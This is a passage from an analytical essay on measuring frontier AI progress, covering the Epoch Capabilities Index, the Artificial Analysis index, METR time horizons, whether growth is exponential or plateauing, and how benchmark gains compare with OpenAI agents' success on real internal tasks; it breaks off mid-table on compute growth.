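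Models also hold the top score for less time than they used to. GPT-4 held it for roughly a year. As of July 2026, no other model had held it for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

### Converting points into time horizons

A score of 174 gives no idea of what a model can do, so Ho and colleagues also related capability to METR's time horizons. They fitted the relationship on about 60 per cent of the models that had both measurements and checked it on the rest:

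time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

For GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65, this gives a horizon of about 3 hours, while METR's estimate on its original tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon doubles whenever capability rises by ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.19 units, which is about 4.5 ECI points. When Epoch AI launched the index, its rule of thumb was that a rise of 5 points went with a doubling. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 14/5 = 2.8 times a year, or once every 12/2.8 = 4.3 months. Epoch AI doesn't specify whether the rule is for the 50 or the 80 per cent horizon, but this should make little difference to the growth rate, since Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time for both.

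The rule is approximate. If a doubling of the time horizon took 4 ECI points, the estimated doubling time would be 3.4 months, and if it took 6, 5.1 months. ECI scores correlate fairly strongly with time horizons (R² of 0.85), and more strongly than most single benchmarks do (median R² of 0.62). Individual models can still deviate from the rule. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have practically the same ECI score, but their horizons on METR's newer task suite are 3 hours 34 minutes and 5 hours 20 minutes, respectively.

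Recent models are a poor check on the rule because their horizons are so uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155, five points above GPT-5, and METR's central estimate of 12 hours makes its horizon 3.4 times as long. That is about 3 points per doubling. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Across that interval, a doubling could correspond to anything from about 1 point to 10. METR's overall trend is a better guide. At 14 points a year, its November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months implies about 4 points per doubling.

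Using the 5-point rule to estimate horizons for the newest models would be a mistake. It would give Claude Fable 5.2 a horizon of about 100 hours, but the models that Ho and colleagues used had horizons of a few hours at most.

The two measures are also not fully independent checks on each other. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that models influence which benchmarks people build, so the 2024 speed-up in both the ECI and time horizons might be a shared artefact.

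### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The other composite in wide use, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII), is much simpler. Artificial Analysis runs models on a fixed list of tests and combines the results with fixed weights. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 on 27 October, with nine tests in four equally weighted categories:

| Category | Tests and their share of the index |
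|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 (hard subset) 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

FrontierCode has 132 tasks from real open-source projects and grades each code change on whether a maintainer would accept it. AA-Omniscience gives credit both for correct answers and for not making things up.

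Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models master them, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists 14 retired tests, more than the index now contains. Each replacement changes what a point means. The Decoder reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4 replaced three tests with new ones in January 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 led version 5 with 65 in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Comparing the 73 with the 65 without accounting for the version changes would wrongly suggest that the best models had got worse over the year.

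Removing easy questions from a benchmark can lower a model's score even when the model hasn't changed. The physics test CritPt had 70 questions, and Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. A model that could answer all 30 of those and half of the other 40 would score 71 per cent on the full set and 50 per cent on the hard subset.

A new version of the index can also change the gaps between models. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points in version 4.3 and by 12 in version 5. Chinese technology site IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) attributes the wider gap partly to private questions, which developers can't train on. Private test sets or hidden answers now make up 60 per cent of the index. That may well have contributed, but the choice of tests matters too. FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science,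 both new in version 5, account for about 7 of the 12 points between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi scored highest of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which stayed in the index. A government that sets its target as a share of the leader's AAII score, as South Korea has, could meet or miss it because of a new version.

Even within a version, a model's score can vary with its effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 gets 35 at the lowest setting and 58 at the highest, which costs ten times as much per task. To compare models over longer periods, Artificial Analysis has launched a separate Progress Index, which places models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale. IT之家 reports that its method is partly based on the ECI's.

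### How the choice of tests affects the scores

A composite measures only what its tests cover. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that many benchmarks bear little resemblance to economically useful work. The AAII gives half its weight to coding and science. Ho and colleagues' method can also give extra weight to a subject by accident. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, the fit would count it roughly twice, even though the questions were the same. Some of the tests are also faulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to rate the other four.

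A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI had earlier found that one general factor explained much of the variation in benchmark scores. It called the next most important factor "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits capability into four dimensions. It estimates that by summer 2026 the best models had passed every group of humans on scientific knowledge and reasoning, while human experts still led on "fluid intelligence".

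The ECI can underrate or overrate a national programme's models. A specialised model, such as one built for translation, can score low despite being very good at its job. A general model can score too high if its developer trained it with the tests in mind or published only flattering results. Epoch AI limits the effect of selective publishing by running its own tests and collecting independent leaderboards. Tuning to benchmarks is harder to correct for, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do it more aggressively. If so, the ECI understates how far those models are behind.

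## Whether the growth is exponential

The highest ECI score has risen in a nearly straight line since late 2024, while time horizons have doubled every few months. Both trends are based mostly on the same models. Each gain of 4 or 5 ECI points goes with roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so linear growth in ECI corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, describes the two trends as one picture with two vertical axes, and thinks neither axis measures capability itself.

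Whether the growth is exponential depends on the unit used to measure it. In the figures that Lewis uses, Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. That single update added more minutes than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it accounted for 1.3 of the about 14 doublings since GPT-2. Lewis suspects that the exponential has as much to do with people as with AI. A task slightly beyond someone's ability can take them many times as long as one within it, so steady gains in AI ability would appear as exponential gains when measured in the hours people take.

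Progress on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, looks linear or exponential depending on the measure. Epoch AI's index of WeirdML results rises in a straight line. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts success on the tasks into the hours a human researcher would need and finds exponential growth, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a doubling time of 4.8 months. Nobody timed people on these tasks, so the hours rest on estimates by four AI models. On the three tasks that the benchmark's creator also estimated, the models' estimates were 3 to 8 times higher. Adjusting for this cuts the hours drastically but lengthens the doubling time only to 5.7 months.

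Progress can be speeding up on one scale and steady on another, so researchers have to choose a scale before they ask whether it has accelerated. As long as the models stay in the same order, changing the scale doesn't change a follower's lag behind the frontier in months, because the dates on which each reached a given level stay the same. A plateau also appears on every scale.

### Eight candidate curves

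In April 2026 Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and the WeirdML index. A straight line in the logarithm means the time horizon is growing exponentially, and an upward bend means it is growing faster than that.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the score and t is the time in years since the first model:

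| Curve | Formula | Progress over time |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Steady |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump, a new rate, or both |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | At most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up very gradually |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Speeds up by the same amount each year |
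| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Speeds up at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Speeds up by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

A curve with more adjustable parameters can follow past data more closely without being any better at forecasting. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves on their predictions, using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve using only models released up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with later scores. It then added the next model and repeated the process until it ran out of data. It calculated errors over several periods but decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over six months.

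Epoch AI also checked how easily each ranking changed when it dropped one model at a time or, for daily series, a tenth of the data at a time. If a rival curve beat the top one in at least 5 per cent of these trials, Epoch AI counted it among the best too. This is a rough guide to which curves are close, not a formal statistical test.

Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit the data best on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. This doesn't prove that reasoning itself caused the speed-up, because developers also began to use much more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer in the same few months.

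WeirdML was the exception, with a single line fitting it best and no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't focused on training models for the benchmark's set-up, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

Lewis offers a different explanation for the speed-up. METR's suite combines very short single-step tasks with longer projects, and progress on it sped up at about the point where models had mastered the short tasks. If a project were a chain of ten steps, a model that got each step right 90 per cent of the time would complete the project 35 per cent of the time, and one that got each step right 95 per cent of the time would complete it 60 per cent of the time. Steady improvement could therefore look like an acceleration once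 the longer tasks begin to dominate the score. The ECI may have a similar problem, since the benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as the older ones.

Lewis's and Epoch AI's explanations both predict no kink in WeirdML, so the WeirdML results can't show which is right. Lewis's explanation predicts no kink because WeirdML is a single benchmark with a fairly gentle slope. Lewis calls the evidence for a measurement artefact far from conclusive.

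Even if the acceleration is real, it may not extend to all kinds of work. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI in its November update, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America.

### Why several curves fit equally well

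Epoch AI could not determine how fast progress was accelerating, because several of the curves that bend upward predicted almost as well as the reasoning split. For example, one invented curve rises by 6 points a year for 18 months and then by 14 points a year. If it starts at 126, it has the same values after one, two and three years as the quadratic y = 126 + 4t + 2t², where t is in years.

| Year | Two lines | Quadratic |
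|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 126 |
| 1 | 132 | 132 |
| 2 | 142 | 142 |
| 3 | 156 | 156 |
| 4 | 170 | 174 |
| 5 | 184 | 196 |

The two-line curve and the quadratic are never more than 1.5 points apart in the first three years. Six months after that, at the distance Epoch AI used for its ranking, the gap is still only 1.5 points, which is within the ordinary scatter of ECI scores. But the two-line curve implies that progress has settled at a new steady pace, while the quadratic implies that it keeps accelerating.

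Jonas Moss had the same difficulty when reanalysing METR's data with four possible shapes for the growth of ability: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. With the straight line, which means exponential growth in hours, models reach a time horizon of one month around September 2028. With the quadratic they reach it in November 2027, and with the curve that levels off they almost never do. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a certain date, but the data gave practically no information about that date.

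METR's Thomas Kwa replied that including the earliest models, which Moss had left out, would narrow the choice to a straight line or a power law that bends slightly upward. Moss added them and found that the shapes still fit about equally well, although any single smooth curve fit the kink in 2024 poorly.

### Choosing the models and the starting date

METR and Epoch AI usually fit their trends only to models that beat every earlier model when they were released. A lucky test result is more likely to set a record, so these points tend to be a little too high. This hardly affects the slope if luck raises the scores by a similar amount throughout. Periods without progress are a bigger problem. If developers released ten models in a year and none set a record, the chart would have no points for that year, and a line through the earlier points would be as steep as before.

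Epoch AI repeated its analysis with three other datasets. One used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. Another used the best score available on each day, which stays flat until a new model beats it. The third also had a value for each day but rose gradually between records, so that several releases close together would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in every version.

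*How to game the METR plot* argues that METR adds models mainly when it expects them to push the frontier, and that an exponential trend then follows almost automatically from METR's logistic curve. The complaint about selection has some basis. METR retested only 14 of 33 models on its newer task suite, partly because some of the others were far behind the frontier when released. But the logistic curve doesn't produce the trend. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gabor Gulyas (2026) replaced it with a curve that can take any shape as long as success never rises with task length. Across 18 models, the doubling time rose from 121 to 130 days.

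The starting date makes much more difference. METR's doubling time is roughly half as long for models released since 2024 as for models released since 2019. Real acceleration would produce this pattern, but anyone who picks a starting date after seeing the chart is likely to pick one just before a run of unusually good models, which exaggerates the change. A later start also leaves fewer models, so each one has more influence on the slope.

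Claims that progress sped up again in 2026 are affected by the choice of baseline period and of which models to count. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but it warns that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate also includes unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

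### The case for a plateau

None of Epoch AI's eight curves levels off. Epoch AI allowed the curved ones to bend only upward, and only those with two straight segments could slow down. The study is therefore good evidence of acceleration since 2023 but almost no evidence against a later plateau. A plateau is the possibility that matters most to followers, because they could catch up with a stationary frontier without improving any faster than they do now.

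Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, argued that the slowdown had already begun. They fitted METR's time horizons with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential and flattens towards a ceiling:

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here h is the time horizon, L is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth and t₀ is the inflection point, the date when the horizon grows by the most hours per month. Their fit put the inflection point in June 2025.

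They also proposed a more elaborate model in which capability is the product of two components, each with its own S-shaped curve: "base" capability, which is what an AI model can do without extended reasoning, and "reasoning", which is what it gains by working through problems. The inflection point for base capability came in November 2024, and the one for reasoning was due in June 2026. On this account, progress looked exponential because reasoning began to improve rapidly just as growth in base capability was slowing, and progress will level off unless developers find another improvement on the same scale.

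A theorem supports the argument. It concerns a product of several S-shaped components that reach their ceilings one after another at even intervals. Suppose four components each double every year at first, so their product grows 16-fold a year. As the first three near their ceilings in turn, the product's annual growth falls to about 8-fold, then 4-fold, then 2-fold, and the product levels off when the last component does. For a long time, someone who saw only the product could mistake its growth for exponential.

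The theorem assumes that the list of components is complete, which is the point in dispute. It also describes growth that slows from one stage to the next, whereas METR's doubling time has become shorter. A component that begins late, as reasoning did in 2024, can speed up growth, but then the mathematics does not rule out another component beginning later.

### How the sigmoid has fared

A sigmoid's ceiling is exactly twice its value at the inflection, since e^0 is 1 and h(t₀) is therefore L/2. On METR's original suite, the models on either side of June 2025 were o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, with 109. A curve that passed between them would have a ceiling of about 3.4 hours. METR has since published much longer horizons:

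| Model | METR's estimate published | Time horizon | Multiple of 3.4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | about 16 hours | 4.7 |
| Best public models | November 2026 | 27 hours | 8 |

Opus 4.5 was above the ceiling before the paper came out, although its confidence interval included 3.4 hours. The interval Lee quotes for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, too high for the curve. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) ranks the fit first in a "hall of fame" of slowdowns that forecasters predicted too early, ahead of repeated forecasts that solar power's growth would soon level off.

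The comparison is imperfect because METR changed its tasks along the way. On the newer suite, o3's horizon was 121 minutes and GPT-5's, released in August 2025, was 214 minutes. A curve passing midway between them on a logarithmic scale would be at about 160 minutes in June 2025, which raises the ceiling to 5.4 hours. That is within the interval for Opus 4.6 but far below the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, on even harder tasks. For the ceiling to be right, METR's latest figure would have to be five times too high.

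Ge and colleagues fitted their curve by minimising the squared error in hours, which helps to explain the failure. A 20 per cent miss on a 5-hour horizon is 60 times as large in hours as a 20 per cent miss on a 5-minute one, so it counts 3,600 times as much. The few newest models, which have the least certain horizons, therefore largely determine where the curve bends. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so both misses count equally. Ge and colleagues also judged their curves on the data they had used to fit them, and acknowledged that their comparison with METR's method was not fair.

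Their two-component model is harder to dismiss because its forecast almost matched METR's exponential until July 2026, so only results since then can test it. A sigmoid's growth rate has halved by its inflection point, so the reasoning component should have been slowing noticeably by the summer. But between June and November the top ECI score rose at about twice its recent average pace, and Kinniment and colleagues still found horizons doubling every 3.6 months. So far there is no sign of the predicted slowdown, but five months is a short test, and part of the ECI's rise may come from Epoch AI's change of method.

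### Why a later plateau is still possible

Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast. That more modest claim holds up, because a sigmoid is practically the same as an exponential well before its inflection. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged, so early data can't determine how high the ceiling is. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its trend, since small differences in the data would lead to "wildly different asymptotes".

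The size of the shortfall is easy to work out. A sigmoid is below its matching exponential by the same percentage as the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 10 per cent of the ceiling it is 10 per cent lower, and at the inflection it is 50 per cent lower, which is a single doubling. Suppose the horizon is 27 hours today, the early doubling time is 3.6 months and the ceiling is 270 hours:

| | Exponential | Sigmoid |
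|---|---|---|
| Today | 30 hours | 27 hours |
| After 11 months | 270 hours | 135 hours |
| After 19 months | 1,080 hours | 216 hours |

Today's 10 per cent gap is too small to detect, because estimates for individual models are uncertain by a factor of two or more. Even the gap after 11 months would be hard to see in one model's results.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, makes the general case for an eventual slowdown in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026). Very few exponential processes continue indefinitely, and AI could run short of energy or chips, or turn out to improve much less on problems without formal answers. These are good reasons to expect a limit, but they don't show where it is.

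For people who don't trust any model of what drives AI, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Counting from 2019, the trend is seven years old, so its chance of ending within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22 per cent. This estimate depends on the starting date, as does METR's doubling time. The current, faster pace began with reasoning models in September 2024, and counting from then gives it a nearly 50 per cent chance of ending within two years.

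### Observations that would tell the curves apart

The clearest sign that growth is not exponential would be a steady change in the doubling time, measured on a fixed set of tasks. The doubling time would shorten if growth were faster than exponential and lengthen if it were approaching a plateau. On the sigmoid above, going from an eighth of the ceiling to a quarter would take 4.4 months, and from a quarter to a half 5.7 months. The next doubling, to the ceiling itself, would never finish. To detect such a change, METR would need many more tasks that take people weeks, and it would have to retest older models whenever it changed the suite.

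The ECI could distinguish a new steady pace from continuing acceleration sooner. In the invented example above, the two curves are 4 points apart after one more year and 12 after two, which is more than the uncertainty of a point or two in strong models' scores. The comparison works only if Epoch AI keeps its method the same or recalculates old scores when the method changes.

A plateau would show up as new models failing to set records, so analysts need to count the models that fall short as well as the record-setters. ECI records have recently lasted only a few months. If the leading companies released new flagship models over a full year and none set a record on tests that were still far from saturated, that would be hard to reconcile with any of the growth rates fitted so far.

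## Whether benchmark growth shows up in real work

AI progress on METR's tasks and the ECI shows no sign of levelling off, but both measure performance on tests, and an economy gains only when AI does useful work. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often AI succeeds at tasks their own staff give it. These success rates are well below what benchmarks suggest, and people disagree about why.

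### What a benchmark leaves out

A benchmark task has to be easy to mark, so its instructions are complete, the model needs nothing from outside the test environment, and the result can be checked with a program or an answer key. METR listed five differences between its original tasks and real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* uses them to argue that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. For example, a program scores every task, so METR had to leave out work whose quality is a matter of opinion. The model never has to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to use a scarce resource efficiently, and few punish a single mistake. An engineer changing a bank's payment system has to deal with all of these conditions.

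Tasks that a program can mark are the easiest to train on, so benchmark scores could rise quickly while other abilities improve slowly. Choosing a research direction, for example, is hard to train because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

METR's researchers roughly rated their original tasks for "messiness". Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, according to Todd's *The most important graph in AI*. None of the tasks was as messy as original research, so this early evidence may not extend to the messiest kinds of work.

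Agents can also do better on real projects than their time horizons suggest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR's Ajeya Cotra cites agents writing a web browser and a C compiler and porting a large game, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people had expected. All these projects had very clear specifications, which suggests that how clearly a task is specified matters at least as much as how long it is.

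### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI's researchers give much of their programming and experimental work to coding agents, AI models that write and run code. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the time a person would have needed.

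These November figures cover only tasks that agents completed on their own. The company's September report also counted tasks in which a human intervened at least once. These made up more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report, according to Gear Live (2026).

Success also varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's published figures with others from its report that appear in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others.

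| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Agents did worst at code for serving models, even though it is fairly easy to check, since a program can test whether it works and how fast it runs. Ease of checking therefore doesn't explain this pattern. Agents possibly did worse because code has to work, while an answer or a summary can pass as a success with unnoticed mistakes. The tasks may also differ in length.

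OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved. The figures would understate the agents' improvement if staff began to delegate harder work, and overstate it if they learned which tasks agents do well and delegated more of those.

### Naam's case against the benchmark charts

In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used OpenAI's data and a similar chart from Google to argue that benchmarks badly mislead people about what AI can do. Naam calculated that AI completes 80 per cent of tasks that are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives roughly 6 and 9 hours, which is 41 and 33 times as long. Naam also found that *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast from 2025, was more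 than 100 times too high.

Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 per cent figure rose far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. Google has published data for only one period, so this part of the argument rests on OpenAI's data alone. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* cites Naam's chart in reply to people who extrapolate benchmark trends and expect AI to transform the world very soon.

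Part of the gap exists because the benchmark figures are extrapolations. They come from converting ECI scores into time horizons at about five points per doubling, a rule based on much weaker models. The longest 80 per cent horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes rather than 33 times. The true gap is probably between the two, since Mythos Preview came out months before October.

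The human hours may also refer to different people. METR's are for someone new to the project, who may need 5 to 18 times as long as a regular maintainer, while OpenAI's estimates probably assume a researcher who knows the work. Naam acknowledges that experts can be up to ten times faster but points out that the gaps are larger, at 33 and 41 times. A tenfold correction would still reduce them to about 3 and 4 times.

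### Why the 80 per cent figure is so low

The 80 per cent threshold makes the result very sensitive to assignments that fail for reasons unrelated to their length. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours and, by METR's formula with a β of 1, an 80 per cent horizon of 30 minutes. Now suppose that 15 per cent of its assignments are too vague for anyone to complete. To succeed on 80 per cent of all assignments, the agent must complete 94 per cent of the feasible ones, so its 80 per cent horizon falls by three-quarters, to 7.5 minutes. Its 50 per cent horizon falls by only 30 per cent, from 120 minutes to 84.

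Naam's adjustment is meant to deal with this problem, and he reports that its uncertainty doesn't change the overall conclusions. But the share of impossible assignments is hard to know, and small errors in estimating it matter. In the example, the 80 per cent horizon is 15 minutes if 10 per cent of assignments are impossible, but if 20 per cent are, the agent can't reach the 80 per cent threshold at any task length.

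Errors in the estimated human times have a similar effect. If OpenAI labels some three-hour tasks as taking 15 minutes, the agents' success rate on "15-minute" tasks falls, and so does the 80 per cent horizon.

People might not reach 80 per cent on the same assignments either. *Where's my ten minute AGI* reports that METR's human testers succeeded on only about half of the one-hour tasks. Many of them lacked the right expertise or gave up early, partly because of how METR paid them, so this isn't a fair measure of professionals. Still, nobody has published a human success rate for OpenAI's assignments, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall is due to the agents.

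Real jobs are full of vague assignments, so employers can't dismiss them as a measurement problem. An agent that guesses what a manager meant is less useful than a good employee, who would ask.

### Whether real work is improving more slowly

If AI improves at real work as fast as it does on benchmarks, doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap between the two means its performance on real work trails its benchmark performance by about 18 months. If it improves more slowly at real work, the gap widens.

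June to October is too short a period to tell whether benchmark growth shows up in real work. METR's doubling time predicts only about one doubling over those four months, and modest errors in OpenAI's estimates could hide much of that increase. The period may also have been unusual, since OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning after a security incident in July, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

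OpenAI's figures for March and October allow a rough calculation over a longer period. The one below applies METR's formula to the two bands of task length, treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints:

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 hours | 11.7 hours | 3.2 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
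| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

In the same data, growth is as fast as METR's at 25 per cent success but very slow at 80 per cent. The agents became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones, so the curve flattened (β fell from 1 to about 0.7). One would expect this if a fairly constant share of assignments failed for reasons other than length. Naam's finding of slow growth and METR's finding of fast growth can therefore both be correct.

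The 50 per cent figures are also closer to the benchmarks in level. METR's 27-hour horizon for the best public models is 12 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes. Newcomers can be slower than maintainers by a similar factor, so the difference in expertise could explain the whole gap.

Growth at 50 per cent success may still be slower in real work. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By the five-point rule, this implies that the time horizon doubles every 3.7 months, or grows roughly 10-fold a year. Doubling every 5 months, as estimated for real work, means roughly 5-fold growth a year. But the 5-month estimate depends heavily on the March success rate on the longer tasks, which was 13 per cent. At 10 per cent, the doubling time would be 8 months, and at 16 per cent it would be 3. The 80 per cent row is even less certain,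 because it describes tasks far shorter than those in the data.

In March the agents succeeded on 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they succeeded on 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks. At success rates in that range, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, and this comparison doesn't depend on a fitted curve. Unless the change came from staff delegating more suitable work, AI is improving quickly at OpenAI's real tasks too.

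### Work that takes judgement

OpenAI's figures mostly cover technical tasks, so they do not show how well AI handles work where even experts struggle to define success. METR's update of 20 November 2026 included two tasks of this kind. In one, models designed evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers judged none of the evaluations useful, but Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a standard METR called "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

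These results don't give a doubling time. Moving from clearly below the bar to borderline above it is progress, but the grades don't show how large that step was or how many more are needed to produce a useful design. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

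### From longer tasks to a larger economy

Growth in time horizons translates into much smaller gains in output, partly because someone has to check the results. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p, checking its work takes a share c of the time a person would have needed for the task, and a person redoes every failure from scratch. The human time required, as a share of doing everything by hand, is

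c + (1 − p)

If checking takes 10 per cent of the time needed to do a task by hand, OpenAI's success rates on two-to-four-hour tasks imply that people who delegated needed 87 per cent of that time in March and 64 per cent in October. Their output on these tasks would have risen by 36 per cent, while the 50 per cent horizon grew 2.6-fold. If checking takes half the time, delegating was still slower than working by hand in October. This is a concern because OpenAI found that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

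The rest of the job limits the gains further. If two-to-four-hour tasks of this kind make up half of someone's work and the other half stays the same, the 36 per cent gain shrinks to 14 per cent. Even an agent that did its half instantly and perfectly would only double the person's output.

In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months to keep their AI agents. But the respondents build AI and mostly do programming, so a hospital or a tax office shouldn't expect the same benefit. OpenAI cautions that the overall pace of its research probably won't match the growth in its agent statistics.

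A government can therefore treat METR's trend as evidence that AI is improving rapidly at well-specified software work, but not as a forecast of productivity. Measured by the time its own experts would need, the tasks AI can handle are likely to be around a tenth as long as the benchmark figure, or shorter if the work must be right 80% of the time. The gap is smaller where experts are scarce, because the work might otherwise go to a newcomer who needs many times as long.

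A government could test whether a national model is good enough by giving it and a frontier model the same few hundred assignments from its own offices. People who normally do this work would time themselves on a sample of the assignments, mark the models' work without knowing which model produced it, and record how long the checking took. Repeating the test every six months with the same assignments would show whether AI was improving at the work the country needs, and whether the national model's lag mattered for that work.

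## What drives the growth: computing power, better methods and AI-assisted research

What drives AI's improvement affects both how long the current pace will last and a national programme's chance of sharing in it. Developers train their models with increasing computing power and find methods that get more capability out of each operation. In the past year, using AI to find better methods faster has also become an important driver, at least at Anthropic.

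### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a unit of training compute buys, relative to some starting year. If a new method lets a developer reach the same capability with half as many operations, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute, E, is training compute, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A:

E = C × A

Suppose a developer trains a model in 2026 with 10^26 operations, using methods six times as efficient as those of 2025. The model's effective compute is 6 × 10^26 in 2025 terms, because a developer limited to the older methods would have needed six times as many operations to match it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

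log₂ E = log₂ C + log₂ A

Yearly growth in effective compute is the growth in compute multiplied by the growth in algorithmic efficiency. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, an older talk, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the compute used to train the most powerful models grew about fourfold a year. Ho and colleagues put the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold.

| | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Doubling time |
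|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4-fold | 2.0 | 6 months |
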